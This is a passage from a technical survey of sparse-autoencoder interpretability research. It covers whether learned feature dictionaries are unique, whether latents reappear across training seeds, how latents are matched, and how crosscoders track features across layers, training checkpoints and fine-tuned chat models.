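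$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K - 1}$$

Here μ is the coherence, the largest overlap between any two atoms. Overlap is roughly cosine similarity without its sign, although the paper first rescales the space to fit the atoms. If *K* is 5, the coherence must be below 1/9 (about 0.11), so any two atoms must be more than 83 degrees apart. If *K* is 50, the coherence must be below 1/99 (about 0.01), so any two atoms must be more than 89 degrees apart. The limit is stricter for larger *K* because many small overlaps can add up.

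The nine-latent dictionary has a coherence of 0.5, because "blue square" and "blue circle" share a colour. This is below the limit of 1 for one active latent, but above the limit of 1/3 for two. The six-latent dictionary has a coherence of 0, so it always meets the condition. If the network only represents one object at a time, both dictionaries meet the condition, so the condition gives no reason to prefer either.

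The theorem proves that a vector has only one sparse decomposition within a given dictionary. Leask and colleagues asked whether there is only one correct dictionary, which the theorem doesn't address, so it doesn't show that canonical units exist.

Real dictionaries don't meet the condition perfectly, so the paper scores them on fidelity and stability. Fidelity is the share of the variation in the activations that the units reproduce. Stability measures how nearly the dictionary meets the condition. A stability of 90% means the condition holds if we ignore the 10% of inputs with the most active units and the 10% of pairs with the greatest overlap.

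The researchers compared five types of SAE, which differ in the activations they keep. These are the average percentages across six layers of Gemma-2-2B, on text from Wikipedia:

| Type of SAE | Activations it keeps | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Those above zero | 75.5 | 85.6 |
| TopK | The 50 largest | 88.7 | 39.3 |
| AbsTopK | The 50 furthest from zero | 88.1 | 39.1 |
| JumpReLU | Those above a learned threshold | 94.9 | 98.4 |
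| BiJumpReLU | Those beyond a learned threshold on either side of zero | 97.3 | 99.8 |

BiJumpReLU, which the paper introduces, had the best average on both scores in all eight combinations of model and dataset, two of which involved image generators. The researchers used the same main training settings throughout, so the other types might do better with settings tuned for them.

The TopK types had low stability mostly because they were set to use 50 latents at a time, which puts the overlap limit at about 0.01. About 37% of pairs of random directions in this model's space would fall below that limit, and the two TopK types scored 39%.

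A high stability score can also hide duplicates. These dictionaries had about 221,000 latents, which form more than 24 billion pairs. Even if every latent had an exact duplicate, only about one pair in 221,000 would be duplicates, too few to affect the score much. But the theorem requires every pair to meet the limit, so a stability of 99.8% doesn't guarantee unique decompositions.

The atoms also don't match the units people consider basic. The researchers compared atoms from three language models with HowNet, a database in which experts describe concepts using about 2,500 basic meanings. A single atom was enough for only about 1% of the meanings tested, and most required more than six. For this comparison, they looked for the most compact dictionaries that scored above 99% on both measures. A larger dictionary might score as well but contain different atoms.

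### When there is only one efficient dictionary

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, ask whether a different dictionary of features could describe the same vectors equally well. They assume that a model builds its vectors from *M* features, at most *K* at a time, and that the features can be recovered from the vectors. If the data are varied enough, no other dictionary can describe the vectors exactly with a smaller maximum than *K*. A dictionary with fewer than *M* entries would need to combine at least 2*K* of them for some inputs.

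Colours and shapes don't contradict the proof, even though the nine-latent dictionary needs only one active latent where the six-latent one needs two. The proof requires every set of *K* features to occur together in many different proportions. If an object can be strongly blue and only vaguely square, its vector doesn't point along "blue square", and that latent can't rebuild it by itself. The proof also requires red and blue to occur together, which never happens if each object has one colour. Real features may fail this requirement too. For example, a word can't start with both S and T.

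The theory predicts that larger dictionaries will keep the common features found by smaller ones and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the decoder directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, at a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more. This is good evidence that larger dictionaries don't simply split every feature into finer ones, although the other 30% lacked a match in at least one larger SAE.

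The theory also predicts that general features lost through splitting will return in large enough dictionaries. In one of the models, the best latent for the prefix "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew and latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" took over some of its cases, but it recovered in the largest dictionaries. The dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use as many latents at a time as the largest ones, so too strict a limit on active latents may have caused it. Chanin and colleagues found that adjusting size and sparsity reduced absorption but didn't eliminate it. However, they studied language models, using public SAEs with at most about 65,000 latents.

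Peng and colleagues use "molecule" for a latent that mixes several atoms. In a 4,096-latent SAE, they found one latent that was active on texts about mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise. They decomposed it into latents from a 131,072-latent SAE, which separated these topics. Leask and colleagues did the reverse, explaining the latents of a large dictionary as combinations of latents like those in a small one.

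Decomposing one dictionary into another doesn't establish which contains the smaller parts, because the reverse decomposition can work too. "Blue square" is the sum of "blue" and "square". But adding the three blue combinations gives three times "blue" plus the sum of the three shapes, which is the same for every colour. So we can also build the colours from the combinations, apart from this constant.

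If this theory is correct, canonical units exist much as Bricken and colleagues imagined them. But Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't prove that atomic features exist. And the list would be complete only once the dictionary contained all *M* features, and nobody knows how large *M* is.

### Units for a chosen level of detail

Zhang and Wang don't require units to be indivisible in every context. In their framework, an atomic interpretable unit is one that an explanation refers to directly, without dividing it further at the chosen level of detail. A dictionary of such units has to meet five criteria:

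- Non-redundancy: no two latents stand for the same concept.
- Completeness: every concept has a latent.
- Monosemanticity: no latent stands for more than one concept.
- No dead units: every latent is active on some inputs.
- Sparsity: only a few latents are active on each input, so that a person can follow the explanation.

The first four amount to a one-to-one match between latents and concepts, which is possible only if the dictionary is the right size. If it has too few latents, some concepts are missing or share a latent, and if it has too many, some latents are dead or redundant.

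The right dictionary size depends on the list of concepts. The six-latent dictionary matches a list of three colours and three shapes, but the nine-latent dictionary better suits a shop that sells nine kinds of object and wants to know which of them a model has recognised.

Across more than 600 SAEs, Zhang and Wang measured how much harder it is to interpret the dominant latents, those with the largest shares of total activation. They gave a language model a latent's label and asked it to rank three texts by how strongly they activated the latent. It put all three in the right order 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the others, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The difference is small, and in two of the seven types of SAE the dominant latents did not score significantly lower.

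Dominant latents were also more often redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent.

Some redundant latents do the same thing in different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M, one latent is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In one sample, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. Their decoder directions have a similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations raised the score of the word "aim" by a similar amount. Although they are clearly two latents by when they are active, their effects are similar enough to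 count them as nearly one.

This framework redefines canonical units by making completeness and atomicity depend on a chosen list of concepts. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that nobody has a full list for a language model, so they rely on indirect tests. The choice of list would matter a great deal to a company checking every feature for danger. A dictionary with a single latent for chemistry could meet all five criteria for a list of school subjects, but it wouldn't distinguish a question about fertiliser from one about explosives.

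## Whether the same features return when the analysis is repeated

An SAE's encoder and decoder start out as random numbers generated from a number called a seed. A researcher can train a second SAE with a different seed and keep everything else the same, including the language model and the text. If the features belong to the model, the second SAE should learn them again. If it doesn't, the list of features fails Leask and colleagues' requirement that canonical units be unique, and a latent that seems to reveal something about the model may depend on the seed.

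### Matching two dictionaries

An SAE's latents have no natural order. If someone shuffled them, keeping each encoder direction together with its decoder direction, the SAE would work exactly as before. Latent 17 in one SAE therefore has no special connection to latent 17 in another, and researchers have to pair the latents before they can compare them:

1. Rescale every decoder direction to a length of 1.
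2. Compute the cosine similarity between each direction in the first SAE and each direction in the second.
3. Choose a partner for each latent. The nearest-neighbour rule takes the most similar latent in the other SAE, even if that latent already has a partner. One-to-one matching gives every latent a different partner and makes the total similarity of the pairs as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possibility.
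4. Count a pair as a match if its similarity reaches a cut-off, usually 0.7.

The two rules can disagree. Suppose SAEs A and B have three latents each, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

The nearest-neighbour rule pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B3, so all three latents of A have a match. One-to-one matching can use B1 only once. Pairing B1 with A1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 0.95 + 0.30 + 0.85 = 2.10. Pairing B1 with A2 leaves A1 with B2, for a total of 0.60 + 0.90 + 0.85 = 2.35. The algorithm selects the second pairing because its total is higher. A1's similarity to B2 is below the cut-off, so A1 counts as unmatched even though B contains a direction very close to it.

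The nearest-neighbour rule also gives a different count if we start from B. B2's nearest neighbour is A1, at 0.60, so only two of B's latents have a match. The rule therefore isn't symmetric, as a criterion of identity must be. One-to-one matching is symmetric, but with a cut-off it isn't transitive across three SAEs.

These problems are less serious in practice. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that one-to-one matching paired most latents with their nearest neighbours. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) tried both rules and got sets of matched latents that overlapped by about 98%.

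### How many latents return

Paulo and Belrose match the latents twice, once by their encoder directions and once by their decoder directions. They call a latent shared if both matchings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7. When they trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents on an MLP in Pythia-160M, 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

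In the Pythia SAEs, most pairs of latents had either high or low similarity, so the cut-off fell between two fairly distinct groups. Even with nine SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of these orphan latents have good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of about 0.10 and was active on characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might never have learned that the model's activations contain the citation pattern.

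Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss function, which has many solutions that small changes can't improve, so training from different starting points can end at different solutions. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a universal list of the features a model uses.

### A reappearance rate for each latent

Gerasimov and colleagues wanted to know which latents return. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. These were TopK SAEs that kept the 64 largest activations. The researchers took one SAE as a reference and calculated a reappearance rate for each of its latents:

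$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a match for latent } i}{95}$$

A latent matches one in the other SAE if their decoder directions have a similarity of at least 0.7. The mean match rate was about 0.75, but few latents had rates close to it. Many returned in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group returned in almost none. The researchers call a latent stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if its rate is at most 0.05.

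They also compared types of SAE at a similar level of sparsity:

| Type of SAE | Average number of active latents | Variation reproduced | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The most repeatable type was also the least accurate. Paulo and Belrose likewise found more overlap between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs. However, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, found TopK SAEs more consistent. They chose the settings that made each type most consistent. They also averaged the similarity of all matched pairs, including rarely active latents, of which their ReLU SAEs had many. The disagreement may therefore be partly about which latents to count.

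Stable and unstable latents respond to different things. Typical labels for stable latents mention the phrase "so as to" or reflexive pronouns, while typical labels for unstable ones mention words that start with "Div" or "Tor". The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the labels for unstable latents and 32.0% of those for stable ones. Using only the label, GPT-5 correctly classified a latent as stable or unstable in 88 of 100 cases, where guessing would get about 50.

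To measure how much stable and unstable latents contribute, Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen latents of each kind from the SAE's reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Unstable latents are active less often, on 0.18% of model tokens compared with 0.44%, so the researchers removed four times as many of them, which more than makes up for the difference. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Unstable latents therefore seem to matter much less individually, at least on ordinary text, though an average over such text is weak evidence about a latent that matters only in rare situations.

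### Why 30% and 75% don't conflict

The mean reappearance rate of 75% looks much more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's 30%. Averaging doesn't explain the gap, because the mean rate equals the share of the reference SAE's latents that have a match in another SAE, averaged across the other SAEs. But Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose also require the encoders to agree. Paulo and Belrose also used larger SAEs, with about 131,000 latents rather than 16,384, on a much larger model, and they found that overlap falls as the number of latents grows.

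The matching rule can make an enormous difference even when the SAEs are the same. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts of data from Gemma-2-2B and compared them with one trained on 500 million model tokens. For one type of SAE, the results were:

| Training data (model tokens) | Encoder and decoder choose the same partner | Both similarities also above 0.7 |
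|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

The SAE trained on 5 million model tokens shares two-thirds of its latents with the reference SAE or almost none, depending on the matching rule. The looser rule seems to count too many latents as shared, since in one example from another type of SAE it matched a latent for medical topics with a latent for mathematical expressions and code. The SAEs trained on less data also reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that two SAEs contain the same latents.

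### The plane and its axes

Latents that don't return when the analysis is repeated may still describe something that does. For example, two surveyors could map the same flat field using different axes. One might record each place's distance east and north of a post, and the other its distance north-east and south-east. A place 3 metres east and 1 metre north of the post is also 2.83 metres north-east and 1.41 metres south-east. Both descriptions are exact, and nothing about the field favours either pair of axes. The surveyors can agree completely about the plane despite using different axes, so only the plane is identifiable.

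This assumes the places are scattered across the field. If they all lay along two roads, one running east and the other north, the first surveyor would need only one number for each place, while the second would need two. A preference for sparse descriptions would then select the axes that follow the roads. Sparsity can therefore make axes identifiable, but only if the data are sparse along those axes.

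In a plane, every new axis is within 45 degrees of an old one if we treat opposite directions as the same, so their similarity is at least 0.71 and would pass the usual cut-off. But in 16 dimensions, there can be two sets of perpendicular axes where no axis in one has a similarity above 0.25 to any axis in the other. If two SAEs used these two sets, a matching test would find nothing in common between them, although they described the same space.

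Gerasimov and colleagues found signs in GPT-2 that the unstable latents of different SAEs share a subspace. They took the decoder directions of one SAE's unstable latents and calculated the subspace that best contained them. It contained the unstable latents of other SAEs nearly as well, even though the individual directions didn't match. By one measure, the unstable directions spread over the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of the 768 available dimensions (59% to 65%), compared with about 80% for the stable ones. That is still many dimensions, so knowing the subspace leaves much about the individual directions undetermined.

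Gerasimov and colleagues then tested the explanation on artificial data made from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 returned with almost every seed and matched the true directions. The 20 in the plane returned only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered the plane itself better than chance. This shows that a shared plane can produce unstable latents but, as they acknowledge, not that all unstable latents in real models arise this way.

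In the artificial data, unlike in the surveyors' field, the 20 directions in the plane were real, because the researchers had used them to make the data. They recovered some of these directions by examining inputs on which only one unstable latent was active, but they had to know how many to look for. So when a latent fails to return, the model may have no preferred axes there, or it may have some that SAEs can't find.

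### When a matching direction isn't enough

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two latents can have the same decoder direction and still never be active on the same input. It also proves that latents can have perpendicular decoder directions even if they are always active together and in the same proportion.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether matched latents have the same effect on the output of two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a latent's contribution from one layer, separately removed the contribution of its match in an SAE trained with another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Depending on the model, the layer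 and the size of the SAE, 12%, 41% or 70% of pairs passed. No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions.

In the setting with the fewest passes, 512 pairs had encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7, and 208 of them failed. Li's formula for the difference that two removals make at the layer itself helps to explain why:

$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

Here *c* is the decoder similarity, *ρ* measures how closely the two latents' activations follow each other across inputs, and *r* is the strength of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. If *c* is 0.7, the error is at least 0.51, just over twice the limit of 0.25, even if both latents are active on the same inputs. A cut-off of 0.7 may be enough to recognise related latents, but it is too low to ensure that they are interchangeable.

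Comparing contributions at the layer predicted the result of the output test for about 99% of pairs, so researchers can usually avoid running the rest of the model. Contributions are a better basis for matching than direction alone, though the percentages may not hold for language models.

Suvorikova and colleagues also treat matching as a matter of degree rather than yes or no. They use optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one set of heaps of earth into another with the least work. Each latent is a heap whose size depends on how often and how strongly the latent is active, and moving earth between latents that are active on different inputs takes more work. In one example, two latents from different seeds both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". The method moved 98.75% of the first heap to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second, so almost all of the first latent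 corresponds to about half of the second. The method handles split latents well, but it doesn't count the features that two SAEs share.

### Making features repeatable

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely measure and report consistency across seeds. If features change with every run, other researchers can't check a claim about a particular latent, and the work of labelling latents has to start again each time. Their measure is the average similarity of the pairs in a one-to-one matching, ignoring sign:

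$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{m} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|\cos\!\left(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|$$

Here *m* is the number of latents in each SAE, and *π* pairs every direction *d* in the first with a direction *d′* in the second. TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M had an average similarity of about 0.80, which doesn't mean that 80% of the latents match. The most rarely active latents had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, and the most frequently active had 0.96. Anyone looking for a rare but dangerous feature therefore has to rely on the latents that are least consistent between SAEs.

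Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to think the same features could return. If no vector has two different sparse descriptions, and the data are varied enough, then any two dictionaries that reproduce the data perfectly must be the same except for the order and scale of their directions. Real SAEs don't reproduce activations perfectly, but in a test on artificial data where the SAE had exactly as many latents as there were true features, TopK SAEs came close to recovering the true directions, with an average similarity of 0.97.

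With twice as many latents as true features, the similarity to the true directions was still 0.95, but the similarity between runs fell to 0.77. Two SAEs can therefore disagree even if each contains nearly all the right directions. Some of this gap arises because the first figure includes only the best-matching half of the latents and the second includes all of them.

Penalising large weights in the SAE's encoder and decoder can increase agreement. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, did this for TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. Among latents that still worked after training, the shared portion rose from under 2% to about 35%, but around 90% of the latents had stopped working. In one setting, 1,699 of 16,384 survived, so the number of shared latents grew by a much smaller factor, from fewer than 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook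 suspect that most of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary.

They also report that steering succeeded about twice as often with the penalised SAE, in 13.0% of trials compared with 6.3% for the ordinary SAE. They tested only latents with valid labels, which included all 300 sampled from the ordinary SAE but only 185 of the 300 sampled from the penalised one. If we count the other 115 as failures, the penalised SAE's success rate drops to 8.0%, a much smaller improvement.

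Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 latents that returned most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reproduced activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. This method avoids the loss of accuracy that comes with ReLU SAEs, but it requires training several SAEs to get one. Some of the chosen latents became less repeatable during the further training, which suggests that less repeatable directions can still help reproduce the activations.

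### Agreement without truth

A method that returned the same list of directions for every model would be consistent but would tell us nothing about the models. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the stability tests of archetypal SAEs had a similar problem. Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs in 2025 as a more stable kind of SAE, in which each decoder direction must stay close to a weighted average of fixed points in the data. The tests used the same fixed points and the same starting directions for every run, so the dictionaries were identical before training began.

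Brzozowski and Chung gave two archetypal SAEs different starting directions and tracked the distance between them, measured as 1 minus the average similarity of nearest neighbours. The distance fell from 0.88 to about 0.35 after 50 million model tokens, while the distance between two ordinary TopK SAEs fell to about 0.17. When they gave two ordinary SAEs the same starting directions, the two ended up more alike than the archetypal ones. The shared start, rather than the restriction on directions, seems to have produced the agreement. They recommend measuring whether runs that start far apart move closer together, not only how similar they are at the end.

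Shared initialization may also affect the results of Ghosh and colleagues. In two of their three published examples of matched latents, the latent has the same number in both SAEs. With many thousands of latents, this is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the SAEs probably started from the same seed. If so, some of the agreement could have existed before training.

The similarity measure itself can exaggerate agreement. If a model's activations all lie far from zero in roughly the same direction, vectors based on them will point in similar directions even if they otherwise differ. Brzozowski and Chung calculated fixed points in Pythia-160M and found that their average similarity to one another was 0.36. It fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the average activation.

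There is good evidence that agreement between ordinary SAEs is not just a product of the method. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, although many labels still scored well. Checking whether latents reappear can therefore detect a failure that labels can miss.

SAEs trained with different seeds share a training objective, so they can all make the same mistakes. For example, they could all learn a combined latent for "blue square" because the sparsity penalty favours it, even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

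## Following one feature through layers, training and different models

When two SAEs trained on the same activations learn different features, the difference comes from the SAEs. Following a feature across layers, through training or into another model is harder because the underlying representation may also differ.

### From one layer to the next

Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so researchers can compare directions in different layers. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, used this to match SAE latents between layers of Gemma 2 without running the model on any text. Their method finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total squared distance between the weights of the two layers' SAEs.

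First, they correct for scale. Activations grow larger in later layers, and so do the thresholds θ above which latents become active. The method multiplies each latent's decoder direction by its threshold and divides its encoder weights by the same number:

$$d' = \theta\, d, \qquad e' = e / \theta$$

The SAE's output stays the same because the longer direction offsets the smaller activation. But two latents that had identical directions of length 1, with thresholds of 2 and 3, are now a distance of 1 apart, so the matching depends on the size of a latent's contribution as well as its direction.

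A language model then compared the labels of matched latents. When matching started from layers 10, 12 and 20, the labels stayed noticeably similar for about five layers. In roughly the first ten layers, almost no matched latents had labels with the same meaning. This may be partly due to the SAEs, since those for early layers differ widely in how many latents they use at a time. Results improved with SAEs that were more alike in this respect.

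Balagansky and colleagues also skipped a layer and used the matched latents to reconstruct its output. After layer 10, this did little damage to the model's predictions. But it worked no better than passing on the SAE's reconstruction of the previous layer's activations, with no matching. The test therefore shows mainly that neighbouring layers are similar.

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, look for the origin of each latent. They compare its decoder direction with those of three other SAEs, trained on the previous layer's output and on the current layer's attention and MLP outputs. The highest cosine similarity in each SAE gives three scores:

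| Similarity to previous layer | Similarity to attention or MLP output | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The feature persisted unchanged |
| High | High | The layer processed an existing feature |
| Low | High | The feature is new |
| Low | Low | Its origin is unclear |

Finding features that vanish requires searching forwards for latents with no good match in the next layer. Linking the best matches across all layers produces a feature-flow graph.

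One such graph ends at a latent for particle physics in layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B. At layer 7, the path passes through a latent with a similarity of 0.82 to an MLP latent for datasets and measurements, but only 0.3 to a layer 6 latent for dark matter. Laptev and colleagues say that layer 7 processed an existing feature, but 0.3 could equally count as low, which would make the feature new. In another experiment, they cut their graphs wherever the similarity to the previous layer fell below 0.5. That rule would cut this path at layer 7 and again at layer 17, where the score is 0.48.

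They also checked whether a latent's supposed predecessors were active at the same position in the text. A latent could have an active predecessor in the MLP on one occasion and in the previous layer on another, so "new" may describe a particular occurrence of a latent better than the latent itself. In Gemma, the most common result was that no predecessor was active.

An intervention gives better evidence of a connection. Laptev and colleagues removed a predecessor's contribution and checked whether the later latent became inactive. Removing the most similar predecessor deactivated the latent more often than removing a random one of the five most similar. When a latent had several active predecessors, they usually had to remove all of them to deactivate it.

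### One latent with many directions

Matching by direction assumes that a feature keeps its direction. A crosscoder doesn't need this assumption. It is an SAE with a single list of latents for several sources of activations, such as layers, saved stages of training or models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, define it as follows, where $a_c(x)$ is the activation vector from source *c*:

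$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^{\text{enc}}_c a_c(x) + b^{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}_c(x) = W^{\text{dec}}_c f(x) + b^{\text{dec}}_c$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The encoder combines all the sources into one activation for each latent, and a separate decoder for each source turns the activations back into vectors. Training minimises

$$L(x) = \sum_c \|a_c(x) - \hat{a}_c(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \sum_c \|d_{c,i}\|$$

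Here $d_{c,i}$ is the decoder direction of latent *i* for source *c*. If a source lacks a feature, the penalty pushes the length of that direction (its decoder norm) towards zero.

A crosscoder counts a feature as the same across layers if it is active on the same inputs, even if its direction changes. An earlier method by Yun and colleagues required the feature to have the same direction in every layer. Crosscoders can also count fewer features. In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, two features persist through several layers and combine to form a third. Separate SAEs for each layer would produce 13 latents, whereas an ideal crosscoder would produce three.

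In an 18-layer model, the directions of most features were more stable across layers than chance would produce, but they still drifted substantially, even between layers where the feature was strong. MLPs seem to pass on many features along a different direction. Matching features by direction could therefore make a feature seem to have disappeared when only its direction had changed.

A crosscoder can also make the opposite mistake and merge two features that are usually active together, because each latent has only one activation. Latents for the letters "coff" and for coffee would be active on much the same ordinary text, so a crosscoder might represent them as one feature that changes direction between layers.

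### Dating a feature in training

Developers often save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Fitting a separate SAE to each one would bring back the problem of matching latents, so several groups have used crosscoders instead. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, from step 0 to step 143,000. They used each feature's decoder norm at a checkpoint to measure how strongly the feature was present there.

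To check this measure, they trained linear probes to predict from a checkpoint's activations whether a latent was active. The probes' errors had an average correlation of −0.867 with the decoder norm. So when the norm was large, the checkpoint's activations usually contained information about whether the latent was active.

Some features existed in the randomly initialised model, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features tended to peak later, although the correlation was moderate (0.31).

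Most features that formed during training stayed above a strength of 0.3 for more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a feature that appears at step 1,000, which can be present in at most 66% of the checkpoints because 11 of them come before that step.

Ge and colleagues also report that the directions of these features before step 1,000 were nearly at right angles to their later directions. The early directions may be mostly noise, because the features were still very weak and their vectors very short. The rotation after step 1,000 is better evidence of change, because the features had formed by then. That rotation was gradual, and the final directions still resembled those just after step 1,000.

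A feature's history can also depend on which checkpoints researchers include. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted a crosscoder to the vectors that models use to score each item in their vocabulary. In Pythia-1B, 24% of the features peaked early and then decayed. When the researchers left out the checkpoints before step 256, the figure fell to 0.02%.

The training step at which a feature seems to appear also depends on the kind of evidence. At step 512, a linear probe on the last layer of Pythia-6.9B could tell almost perfectly whether a sentence needed a singular or plural verb, but the model's own verb choices were no better than chance. He et al. found that small models closed this gap between probe and behavior sooner if the scoring vectors learned faster.

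Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, dated features by when they affect a task. For each latent, they estimated how much switching it off would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb, and then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect:

$$\text{share}_c = \frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}_{c'}|}$$

IE is the intervention's effect, approximated from gradients. The comparison covered Pythia-1B after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion model tokens of training. At these three points, a latent for plural nouns that describe people had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30, and one for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. Features for particular pieces of words tended to give way to features for grammatical categories, and new features kept gaining importance after accuracy had levelled off.

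A latent for "man" had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46, so it mattered early and late but hardly at all in between. The feature may have disappeared and come back, or the model may have kept it without using it for this task. The latent's decoder norm at the middle checkpoint would help to decide between these explanations.

### Before and after fine-tuning

Companies usually fine-tune a base model, meaning that they train it further, to turn it into a chatbot. A crosscoder can compare the two versions by the relative size of each latent's decoder directions:

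$$r_i = \frac{\|d_{\text{chat},i}\|}{\|d_{\text{base},i}\| + \|d_{\text{chat},i}\|}$$

A latent with norms of 0.9 in the base model and 1.1 in the chat model has a score of 0.55, so it counts as shared. One with norms of 0.02 and 0.98 has a score of 0.98 and counts as specific to the chat model.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The scores formed three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 latents specific to each model and the rest shared. Nearly all the shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models. A few thousand had unrelated or opposed directions, which sorting by size alone would miss, perhaps because the fine-tuned model used an existing concept in a new way.

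Most of the model-specific latents were hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues also report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that such latents tend to be polysemantic and active on many inputs. Some may not be specific to one model, because there are two ways the sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look model-specific.

The first is shrinkage. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length *s* to a model's activations, and the crosscoder reproduces it with length *w*. Training then minimises

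$$(s - w)^2 + \lambda w$$

The best length *w* for a feature of strength *s* is *s* − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a feature with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model gets lengths of 0.8 and 0. Its score rises from 0.83 to 1, so it appears absent from the base model.

The second is splitting. A shared latent with an activation of 1 and two decoder directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2. Two model-specific latents that are active on the same texts, each with one direction of length 1, also have a total penalty of 2, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared latent. Lindsey and colleagues mention an alternative penalty that would be only 1.41 for the shared latent, but it makes model-specific features harder to find.

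To test a latent that looks specific to the chat model, researchers can check whether the base model's activations contain its direction. They find the multiple β of the latent's contribution that best fits a set of vectors *y*:

$$\beta = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \|y(x) - \beta\, f_i(x)\, d_{\text{chat},i}\|^2$$

For shrinkage, *y* is the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reproduce. In the example, this part contains 0.2 of the feature, and the latent contributes 0.8, so β is 0.25. For the chat model, the latent's own contribution is added back, so β is 1/0.8 = 1.25. Dividing the base model's β by the chat model's gives 0.2, which matches the feature's true relative strength in the base model. For splitting, *y* is the part that the crosscoder did reproduce, and a ratio near 1 suggests that another latent already represents the feature in the base model. A truly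 specific latent should have a ratio near zero in both tests.

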